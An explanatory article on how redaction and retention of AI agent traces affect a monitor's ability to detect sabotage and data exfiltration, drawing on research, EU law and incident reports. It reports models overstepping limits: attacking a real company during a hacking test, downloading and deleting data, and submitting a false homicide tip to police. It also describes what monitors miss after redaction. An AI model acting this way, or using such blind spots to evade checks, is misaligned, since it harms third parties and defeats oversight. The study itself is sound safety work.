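# Redacting AI agent traces and detecting sabotage: how much a monitor needs to see

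## What an agent trace contains and how it is redacted

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and chooses which tools to use. The OECD's definition, as given in PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals. A company might connect such an agent to its customer database and email system and have it send monthly statements. While the agent works, the surrounding software keeps an ordered record of the run, called the agent trace. Engineers read traces to find out why a run failed. A monitor, which can be a model, a program or a person, scores them for harmful behaviour.

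A trace holds whatever the agent handled, which often includes names, account numbers, private messages and passwords. Companies therefore redact many traces, removing or disguising some of the content before anyone reads it. Redaction protects the people in the data, but it can also remove evidence a monitor needs to notice sabotage or data theft. How much evidence it removes depends heavily on the kind of redaction.

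### The parts of a trace

Tracing software usually divides a run into spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a request to the model or the use of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard that many tracing products build on, lists the fields a span can contain. System instructions set out the model's role. Messages contain the conversation, including the user's request and the model's replies. Tool calls have fields for the tool's name, the arguments the model passed to it and the result. Most of the other fields are metadata, such as the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) in its input and output, identifiers, and the type of any error.

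Spans nest inside one another. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, one span covers a turn of the agent's work, and each model request and tool use within that turn has its own span. A tool span has one child span for the wait for permission and another for execution. When the agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's spans appear beneath the tool span that started it, so a reader can follow the delegation in a single trace.

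Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an action or an answer. A monitor can read this text along with the model's actions and final outputs, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies it separately. Not every trace includes it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can log the text of the model's responses if the operator asks for it, but Anthropic leaves the thinking out of that log entry.

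### Who reads a trace

The operator, the company that runs the agent, is usually the first reader of a trace. The model provider may be another, since every prompt passes through its systems. It may also keep a copy, unless the customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing. The two roles can overlap, as when OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* directs developers who use its Agents SDK to inspect their traces in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform. Companies that sell tracing software, such as Sentry and LangWatch, may hold a copy too.

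Outside evaluators see traces less often. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves from what METR published, so METR saw more than the public did.

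An automated monitor reads far more traces than any person could. It may run inside the operator's own systems or at the provider, and may pass runs it flags as suspicious to a human reviewer. Before the monitor receives a trace, a trusted program called the exporter can convert the raw trace into the version the monitor is allowed to see.

### One step in five forms

Suppose an agent must send customer A's statement to customer A at `a@example.com`. In the honest run, it does so with an email tool. The harmful run is the same except that the agent sends the statement to `x@example.com`, which belongs to someone with no right to see it. An exporter could pass on this step in any of the following forms.

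| Form | Honest run | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Requested: `a@example.com`. Sent to: `a@example.com` | Requested: `a@example.com`. Sent to: `x@example.com` |
| Placeholder | Requested: `[EMAIL]`. Sent to: `[EMAIL]` | Requested: `[EMAIL]`. Sent to: `[EMAIL]` |
| Pseudonym | Requested: `person-1`. Sent to: `person-1` | Requested: `person-1`. Sent to: `person-2` |
| Comparison fact | Recipient matches the requested customer: yes | Recipient matches the requested customer: no |
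| Metadata only | `send_email`, succeeded, 1.2 seconds | `send_email`, succeeded, 1.2 seconds |

A placeholder is a generic label that replaces every value of one kind. Placeholders make the two runs identical, although the trace still shows that an email was sent to a recipient. A metadata-only trace keeps tool names, counts, timings and status but drops all content, so the two runs look the same here too. Claude Code, for instance, records the size of a tool's input in bytes, so some metadata would differ if the wrong address were longer, but the size would not show whose address it was.

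A pseudonym is a substitute token that stays the same for the same value. The monitor cannot identify `person-1`, but it can detect that the statement went to somebody else. This works only if the exporter gives a customer the same token under every description. If the request names A by account number and the email tool uses an address, a simple substitution would produce two tokens even in the honest run. The exporter must also set how long a token lasts. If a token is stable only within one run, the monitor cannot use it to tell whether two runs concerned the same customer.

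With a comparison fact, the exporter does the check before redaction and passes on only the result. This discloses very little about A, but someone must have decided in advance to compare the recipient with the request.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest published counterpart to this example in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built a synthetic workflow that was meant to deliver 64 records belonging to customer A but delivered 16 belonging to customer B, and they exported its trace in several ways. Pattern-based redaction turned both customers' identifiers into placeholders, which their diagnostic program treated as unknown. Deleting named fields removed the requested identity and the owners of the records. Another export included comparison facts stating that none of the records belonged to the requested customer, and another used pseudonyms, which gave the request and the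 records different tokens. The program could correct the fault from the raw trace, the comparison facts or the pseudonyms, but not from the other two exports. The planted fault was ordinary and no agent meant any harm, but a monitor would need the same evidence of whether the data belongs to the person in the request.

### Harm and detection rates

Exfiltration means moving data to a place or person not authorised to have it, so the harmful run above counts as exfiltration whatever the reason for it. Sabotage means deliberately doing harm or spoiling work while appearing to do the task, so it requires intent. An agent could sabotage the statements without exfiltrating any data, for example by altering the balances. A wrong recipient in a trace shows that something went wrong, but the reviewer may need the chain of thought or other runs to tell whether the agent meant it.

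Two rates describe how well a monitor separates harmful runs from honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake:

- true positive rate = harmful runs flagged / all harmful runs
- false positive rate = honest runs flagged / all honest runs

If 20 of 10,000 statement runs are harmful, a monitor that flags 15 of the 20 has a true positive rate of 75%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 honest runs, its false positive rate is about 1%. Even at that rate, reviewers would have 115 flagged runs to open, and only 15 would be harmful. Monitors usually give each run a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a run counts as suspicious. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but generally misses more harmful runs, so either rate means little without the other.

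### How redaction tools find what to remove

The oldest redaction method is the pattern rule, which searches text for strings with a known format, such as an email address or a sixteen-digit card number. By default, the French AI company Mistral applies these rules to traces on the machine that produced them, before they reach its platform. Mistral's *Data redaction* calls the method "a safety net, not a guarantee", because personal information in ordinary prose has no fixed format.

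Passwords and access keys are harder to redact than email addresses. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes three layers of detection. The software first looks for the known key formats of companies such as AWS and GitHub, then for a vendor-style prefix followed by a random-looking string, and then for context, such as the phrase "the admin password is" followed by a value. The second and third layers act only if the value looks random enough to be a real credential. LangWatch considers removing too much as serious a bug as a leak, and keeps ordinary identifiers readable.

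*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs. Its redaction rules made both errors. In one test, they missed a planted token in all ten runs because it matched none of the formats they covered. Three other rules matched any unbroken string of 32 or 40 letters and digits, so they would have removed harmless identifiers such as the codes that mark versions of a program. The developers narrowed these rules to the vendors' prefixed key formats, reasoning that, for an evidence system, destroying the identifiers used to find its records is worse than missing a secret.

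With field removal, an operator can list fields such as `recipient` or `billing_id` as sensitive, and the exporter deletes or blanks their contents regardless of what the values look like. Mistral offers a similar strict mode, which it says erases most prompt and response content. The same value may still appear elsewhere in the trace. In the wrong-customer run of Xu and colleagues, A's email address remained in encoded form inside a notification after field removal.

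Trained detectors use a model to judge from context which words are private. OpenAI released one of these, Privacy Filter, in April 2026, with weights that anyone can download and run locally. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight categories: private persons' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and "secret", which covers passwords, API keys and other credentials. The filter assigns each token to one of 33 classes. One class is for text to leave alone, and each category has four, which mark whether the token begins, continues or ends a private passage or forms one by itself. A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that the mask is less likely to stop halfway through a phone number. Users can adjust the filter to mask more or less, and can choose between a label for each category and a single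 label for everything.

OpenAI illustrates the filter with a short business email from Maya Chen to Jordan. The filter replaces both names with `[PRIVATE_PERSON]`, a product's launch date with `[PRIVATE_DATE]`, and a project file number with `[ACCOUNT_NUMBER]`. A reader can still follow what kind of message it was but, as with the misdirected statement, can no longer tell the two people apart by name.

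The model card reports recall, the share of private tokens that the filter catches. A monitor's true positive rate uses the same formula but counts runs instead of tokens, so neither figure can be inferred from the other. Recall was 98% on a synthetic benchmark of personal data and 96.5% on credentials in program code, but in the code benchmark a quarter of the tokens that the filter marked as secret were not secrets according to the labels. In short English examples made to test the effect of context, recall was 86% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the value and 58% when the value stood alone. For secrets, recall was 71% with such a phrase and 36% without one. Tool arguments sometimes contain little more than bare values, although the field name may give the filter some context. OpenAI also cautions that in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, excess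 redaction can remove context that reviewers and auditors need.

### What tracing tools record by default

Many operators never change their software's default settings, so the defaults determine much of what a monitor can read. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in. Anthropic's Agent SDK exports nothing until the operator turns telemetry on, and then it exports only structure, such as durations and tool names. OpenAI's Agents SDK, by contrast, has tracing on by default, and in its code on GitHub, the setting that adds the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls also defaulted to "True".

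Sentry, whose software tracks errors in applications, has expanded what its agent tracing collects by default in some versions of its software. In 2025 its *Data Privacy* page listed only metadata as collected by default. In August 2026 the page also listed prompts, system instructions, responses, tool arguments and tool results. Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel* explains the change in version 11 of its JavaScript software by noting that the old switch was all or nothing and that knowing which user was involved often makes a confusing error obvious. The new default also applies to Sentry's Python software from version 3.0, but its *Ruby SDK Releases* (2026) shows the old switch still off by default in the Ruby version of 1 September.

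The change gives a monitor only limited help with the misdirected statement. Sentry's standard scrubbers, where the operator has them on, replace email addresses in the newly collected content, along with card numbers, bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and one type of access token. In 2025 the step would have reached a monitor as metadata. In 2026 it would also include the email's content, with both addresses replaced. A recipient's name in the body of the email would remain, since the scrubbers don't cover names. LangWatch and Mistral also collect content and mask email addresses by default. None of these companies documents using pseudonyms or comparison facts by default.

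Metadata can also contain personal information. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, exports from Cowork, another of its agents, include users' email addresses, connected folder paths and error messages regardless of the content setting, and the error messages sometimes repeat part of the request that caused them.

### Never recorded, masked, or deleted

A monitor may lack the recipient's address for three different reasons, and they leave an investigator in very different positions.

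The tracing software may never have recorded the content. LangWatch's "drop" setting strips content on arrival, before storage, so changing permissions later cannot bring it back. Traces stored before the operator added the drop rule keep their content.

The software may have recorded the address and then masked it, in which case it matters whether the original was kept. LangWatch's "restrict" setting keeps the full content but hides it from everyone outside a chosen group, which the operator can widen at any time, even for old traces. LangWatch's scrubbing of personal data overwrites the value before storage. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the trace. If the original is kept, a monitor that reads the masked version could refer a suspicious run to someone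 with permission to open the original.

The software may instead have recorded the full address and deleted it after a set time. If the company deletes traces after thirty days, a monitor can still check recipients as the emails go out, but an investigator who first hears of the misdirected statement from customer A three months later will have no trace to read.

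## The case for redacting traces before a monitor reads them

Companies and researchers disagree about how much of a trace a monitor should read. The most protective view is that the exporter should redact the trace first and pass on only what the monitor needs to look for harm. The argument for this is that a trace can bring together information that was stored separately. For example, a bank may keep its customer records, the password for its email system and its method of scoring loans in three places with different access rules. If an agent uses all three, it copies parts of each into its trace, and anyone who can open the trace can read them all.

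Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If an outside company runs the monitor, it needs its own copy of the trace and may make backups or send flagged runs to its staff. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. With ten copies, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Redacting nine of the ten doesn't change that chance, but anyone who steals one of those nine sees labels in place of the addresses and passwords.

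The case for redaction is strongest for credentials. A leaked password lets a stranger act as the agent, and a monitor rarely needs the password's value to judge what the agent did with it. The case is less clear for personal data, since the only evidence in the misdirected statement was who owned the email address. Trade secrets are harder still, because the steps an agent took can be both the secret and what the monitor has to check.

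### Private data in agents' internal messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) starts from the principle that an agent should expose sensitive information only where its task requires it, and measures how often agents break this rule in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of private fields, typically 29, and a list of the fields the task needs, typically three. For example, an agent that schedules a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Two experts in each domain decided which fields belonged on the list. The researchers counted a leak whenever any other vault field appeared in a channel, whether or not an outsider saw it.

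The scenarios ran on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent, which produced 4,979 usable traces. The single agent leaked private data in its final answer in 43.2% of its traces, and the pair did so in 27.2%. But private data appeared in the messages between the two agents in 68.8% of traces and in their shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of traces, it appeared in the messages or the memory but not in the final answer. The rate for messages ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

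A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, also covered tool arguments and system logs, two channels that often end up in traces. Agents put unneeded private data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. System logs leaked more often because they included the chain of thought, where a model sometimes worked through private details that it then left out of the tool call. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool arguments and 85% for logs.

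These rates describe how much excess data a trace contains, not how often a reader misuses it. El Yagoubi and colleagues separate three levels: sharing more than the task needs, the added risk this creates, and a breach in which data reaches someone unauthorised. They mainly measured the first, and accept that it may be tolerable where the operator trusts its agents and secures its logs. The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. In scenarios without an attacker, messages leaked data in 69.3% of the main traces but in 28% to 35% of cases in a smaller test of four agent frameworks.

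The study also gives a reason to doubt simple redaction. Of the leaks the researchers sorted by type, 82% were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. In a test on 1,000 trace segments, planted markers and pattern rules together found 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93.4%. An exporter that relied on patterns alone would therefore pass much of the private data to the monitor. The judge had to read the original text to find the leaks, although the researchers gave it only one segment at a time and masked the scenario's identifier. A monitor that looks for privacy violations may therefore need the content that redaction removes.

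The researchers also tried to mask unneeded fields in messages and memory while the agents worked. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the masked data. An exporter avoids this problem by redacting a copy and leaving the agent's own data alone, so any missing data affects the monitor instead of the agent.

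### Trade secrets in the record of the work

Companies increasingly give agents "skills", packages of written instructions, scripts and templates for a specialised job. A skill for screening drugs might contain a private scoring formula. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested whether someone with only the traces can recover such a skill, and whether redaction prevents it. The benchmark has 154 skills and 75 long tasks in seven domains, and a program checks the result of each task.

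One agent first completed a task with the skill and left a trace. A second agent, which did not have the skill, then attempted the same task with help drawn from the traces. In one version a model wrote a new skill document from them, in another several agents wrote and revised one, and in the third the second agent received similar traces as examples. The researchers scored each attempt by the share of the checking program's steps that it passed, and calculated how much of the skill's benefit the traces had passed on:

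- skill transfer = (score with traces − score with no skill) / (score with the original skill − score with no skill)

Six models scored an average of 68.0% with no skill and 76.5% with the original skill. Raw traces recovered about half to two-thirds of the difference.

| Help drawn from the traces | Score, raw | Score, redacted | Transfer, raw | Transfer, redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill document written by one model | 73.5% | 67.5% | 64.7% | −5.9% |
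| Skill document revised by several agents | 73.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% | −20.0% |
| Similar traces as examples | 71.8% | 65.5% | 44.7% | −29.4% |

To redact a trace, a model first reads the skill and lists its secrets, such as formulas, thresholds and choices of tool, and a person removes duplicates. A second model then rewrites the trace, replacing the listed items with general descriptions but keeping the final answer, the order of the steps and the evidence of tool use. Negative transfer means that the second agent did slightly worse with the redacted traces than with no help.

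The protection was weaker on the hardest tasks, where a skill document written from raw traces raised the score by 6.5 points and one written from redacted traces still raised it by 4.8. The other two methods gained nothing from redacted traces on these tasks. An exporter can protect a procedure much better if the skill's owner tells it what is secret. In a comparison using Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the traces without the list of secrets left 51.6% of the benefit available to a single model writing a skill document, compared with −36.6% with the list.

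The redacted traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the audit evidence, which Xu, He and Fung define as final answers, tool names, the file paths that the checking program uses and the required output fields. That evidence mostly concerns whether the agent delivered the right result in the right form. Two people rated 50 redacted traces for their usefulness in an audit, and the average score was 6.48 out of 10. A score of 5 to 6 meant that a reader could roughly tell what the agent did but could not locate a specific error, and 7 to 8 meant that the workflow was clear but some details were missing. None of the tests involved sabotage. An agent could sabotage work by changing one threshold, and the rewriting removes thresholds.

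The method's second layer adds harmless invented steps to some traces, such as a check of the computer's software with a made-up result, so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on those traces. This layer would be unsuitable for a monitor, which could mistake the invented steps for the agent's own actions.

The researchers had publicly released traces in mind. If the company that owns the skill also runs the monitor, it learns little new from the traces. Their results matter more when a vendor or model provider runs the monitor, because it could learn the procedure from the traces.

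### Data minimisation and the duty to keep logs

The principle behind this view is also law in the European Union. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This rule, known as data minimisation, already applies to traces that contain information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, suggests ways to follow it in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation. These include filtering out some categories of data, substituting synthetic data, and anonymising or pseudonymising what remains. The draft concerns web pages collected to train models, so an operator can apply it to traces only by analogy.

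Data minimisation does not always favour the most heavily redacted trace. A monitor checking that statements reach the right customers does not need the account balances, but a trace that gives it no way to compare recipients may be inadequate. How much the law allows a monitor to read therefore depends partly on how well the monitor works with less data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep records. They cover "high-risk" systems, which Euronews (2025) illustrates with software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications. An agent that assesses loans would be a likelier candidate than one that only emails statements. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it and is usually the operator in the sense used so far. Three articles matter here:

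- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the records must help to identify risks, to monitor the system after its release and to let deployers oversee its operation.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* makes an exception where other law provides otherwise, and mentions data-protection law in particular.
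- Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty, also with a minimum of six months, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* explains.

None of these three duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing loan applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that other parts of the Act are already in force, including its prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models. An operator may have to keep logs now under other laws, such as those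 on financial records.

Once the three duties begin, they will govern what a system must be able to record and how long companies must keep it, but not who may read the logs. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists specific content, including the input data that produced a match. For other high-risk systems it gives only the purposes the logs must serve, so a log with masked identities might be enough if it still serves them. The Act deals with access separately. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation where they need it for their work. A new Article 75a lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, order companies under its supervision to give access to their systems and to retain data. A company could therefore keep a complete log for six months and still withhold its content from an everyday monitor.

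Companies have had little official guidance on combining the EU AI Act and the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds that the two laws overlap but are in some tension, because the AI Act regulates product safety while the GDPR protects individual rights. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that companies were still waiting for joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB, and that a final version could come by the end of the year. Regulators have also begun to look at agents directly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that it had recently talked with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

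### Opening the original when there is cause

The main objection to redaction is that it can remove the only sign of harm, as the placeholders did with the misdirected statement. Supporters can reply that if the operator keeps the originals, a reviewer can open the original of any run the monitor flags, and the store can record who opened it and why. In the earlier example of 10,000 statement runs, reviewers would open only the 115 flagged originals.

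This reply assumes that something in the redacted trace gives cause to open the original. In that example, the originals of the five harmful runs that the monitor missed would stay unopened, however much evidence they contained. If redaction reduced the number of harmful runs flagged from 15 to three, 17 originals would stay unopened.

Some harmful actions would still look suspicious after redaction. If an agent assigned to send one statement downloaded thousands of customer records, the tool names and counts could be enough to justify opening the original trace.

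Suspicion can also come from outside the trace. Reviewers could open some originals at random, but a 1% sample of the 10,000 runs would contain, on average, only 0.2 of the 20 harmful ones. A complaint from customer A would also give them a reason to open the original, but they could do so only if the operator still had it. Opening originals in response to suspicion therefore requires the operator to keep sensitive data for some time, during which it remains a target for thieves.

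It also matters whether redactions are visible. Xu, He and Fung instruct their rewriting model to drop secret values and replace specialised checks with generic phrases such as "validated output structure", all without marking its changes. This makes sense if the reader might be a competitor. A reviewer, however, wouldn't know to ask what was removed, and might mistake the generic phrase for the agent's own account of its work. A visible placeholder would at least show the reviewer that the original contains something more.

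## The case for letting the monitor see and keep full content

Redaction requires someone to decide in advance which parts of a trace count as evidence, and the case for full access is that nobody can do this reliably. The harm may lie in one value that looks routine, show only when a reader compares many sessions, or go unrecognised for months. Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, when it began requiring even customers with zero data retention contracts to let it store their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models.

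### Evidence in a single value

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test gave the model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, which Anthropic described in a September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and attacked it, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

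The assigned task was to attack a company, so a metadata-only trace of the incident would have looked much like the trace of a proper exercise. A placeholder such as `[COMPANY]` would have hidden the most important difference, the target's identity. A field such as "target belongs to the exercise: no" could have preserved that difference, but none of the instructions listed the systems in the exercise, so an exporter would have had nothing to compare the target with.

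A model's reasoning is an uncertain substitute for such values. Opus 4.7 recognised in its chain of thought that the company was real, which could have alerted a reviewer even with the name masked. In another incident, however, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although its tools were returning clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A reviewer needed those tool results to see that the reasoning was wrong.

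### Harm spread over many sessions

Some harm can't be recognized from a single run, even if the monitor can read all of it. If an agent sends customer A's statement to `x@example.com`, a reviewer may assume it was a mistake. If the same address appears in the runs of forty customers, a mistake is much less likely. A monitor can't make that comparison if it discards each run after reading it or receives placeholders instead of addresses.

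OpenAI, which offers zero data retention to approved business customers, agrees that this is a problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation could look like ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned attack.

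To connect the two conversations, a monitor must keep something from the first until the second takes place. A summary or a risk score would hold less private data than the full text. But a summary would include only what seemed relevant at the time, and because the first conversation seemed harmless, it might leave out the details that link the two.

### Anthropic's 30-day retention policy

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers the models it calls Mythos-class. The first two, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, share one underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 is limited to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that every prompt and output is stored for 30 days, including when a customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.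 An agent's software usually sends the earlier steps and tool results back to the model with each new request, so the stored prompts can contain much of the trace.

The rule affected organisations with zero-retention terms, which have to turn retention on in any workspace where they want to use the new models. Their other workspaces can stay as they were. Nothing changed for consumer plans, whose data Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrides existing zero-retention agreements for this traffic, with no opt-out. A company that objected could only stay with older models or switch to another provider.

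The main reason Anthropic gives is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. State espionage and data extortion can also extend over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that misuse can involve several accounts, and that some attackers use credentials stolen from business customers. Their requests then appear to come from a legitimate customer, and Anthropic says it can hardly detect them without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Forrester also lists fewer false alarms among the aims.

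Most of these reasons concern people who misuse a model. Anthropic also mentions agents that misbehave on their own, and the same logic applies because an agent could spread sabotage over many runs. But Anthropic designed the rule mainly with attackers in mind, and 30 days may not be the right period for finding sabotage.

According to Forrester, Anthropic says it will not train new models on the stored data or use it for any purpose other than safety. Automated systems review the data, and by default no employee can read it. If those systems flag a conversation, a reviewer from a small approved group can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The education company DeepLearning.AI notes in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*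 that flagged content can remain for up to two years.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its decision to require data retention would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

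### Searching old traces for something new

The break-ins during testing show that evidence can turn out to matter long after the event. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (stored records of runs) and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a batch the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That break-in had happened in January, at least six months earlier. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, would no longer have had the record.

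The test was supposed to have no internet connection, so in January a reviewer would have had little reason to check whether an address belonged to an outside system. By August, Anthropic knew what to look for, and it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the open internet. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

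Redaction could have made the first pass useless. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for instance, masks web addresses it classifies as private. A placeholder such as `[IP_ADDRESS]` would have replaced both the public addresses Anthropic was looking for and the internal ones a closed test normally contains. An exporter could have marked which addresses were public, but only if its designers had foreseen that a monitor would need to know.

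Full transcripts also helped Anthropic investigate why the models acted as they did, which matters because sabotage requires intent. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation. It then edited the evidence the models saw and restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts. Clearer signs that the network was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

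Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. An investigator with only a redacted transcript could not repeat this experiment properly, because a model restarted with placeholders in place of the redacted content would face a different situation from the original.

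### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious events, in which models took four kinds of unintended action: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

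One of these cases is a good test of how much content a reviewer needs. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the form there to submit a tip from an invented witness, who claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) repeats Anthropic's observation that the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything "destructive", but had not prohibited using forms in general. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

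Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It had been reviewing old transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones like this until last. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in their own records.

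The discovery depended on a stored record of the run. To recognise a false tip, a reviewer needed the text that Claude had entered and the identity of the site. To judge whether the model had broken a rule, the reviewer also needed its instructions. Some forms of redaction would have left enough of this evidence:

| Version of the trace | What a reviewer could have read on 28 September | Enough to find the false tip? |
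|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules applied | The whole tip, which contained no email address or phone number | Yes |
| Trained detector applied | The tip, perhaps with the street and web address masked | Probably |
| Form text removed | A submission to a police website | Enough for suspicion, but not for proof |
| Metadata only | A successful form submission | No |
| Deleted after 30 days | Nothing | No |

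Anthropic's publication supports the second row. When the company quoted the tip, it replaced the street's name with a general description, and readers can still see that the model posed as a witness. The metadata would have shown nothing unusual, because the instructions allowed the model to submit forms. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times the model submitted them anyway. In that test, a record of the submission would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

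The age of the trace was a greater obstacle than light redaction. The tip was 72 days old when Anthropic found it, so a 30-day retention limit would have deleted the record six weeks earlier. The June policy doesn't set the limit for Anthropic's own test logs, and it doesn't cover Haiku 4.5, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Mythos and Fable. If a customer with a zero-retention contract had run the same task on Haiku, Anthropic would have had no stored transcript to search, and the tip could have been found only through the customer's own trace.

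In this case, Anthropic ran the agent, provided the model and reviewed the logs, and the material came from public web pages, so storing it put little private data at risk. The incident is a strong argument for companies to keep full records of their own tests, but a weaker one for a provider to store what a bank or hospital sends it.

### Slow detection despite full records

The same case counts against the idea that full access brings prompt detection. Anthropic had the text of the tip from the first day, took 72 days to find it and waited another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Meanwhile, similar behaviour continued elsewhere. Novaknown, citing press reports, says Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August. Nobody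 processed them, but finding the tip sooner might have led Anthropic to check its other tests that used government forms.

Supporters of retention can reply that storing a trace lets someone read it later, though someone still has to read it. Without the logs, the tip would probably have stayed in the police records as an anonymous message. Because Anthropic found it, the company could stop the test, warn the police and begin changing its training.

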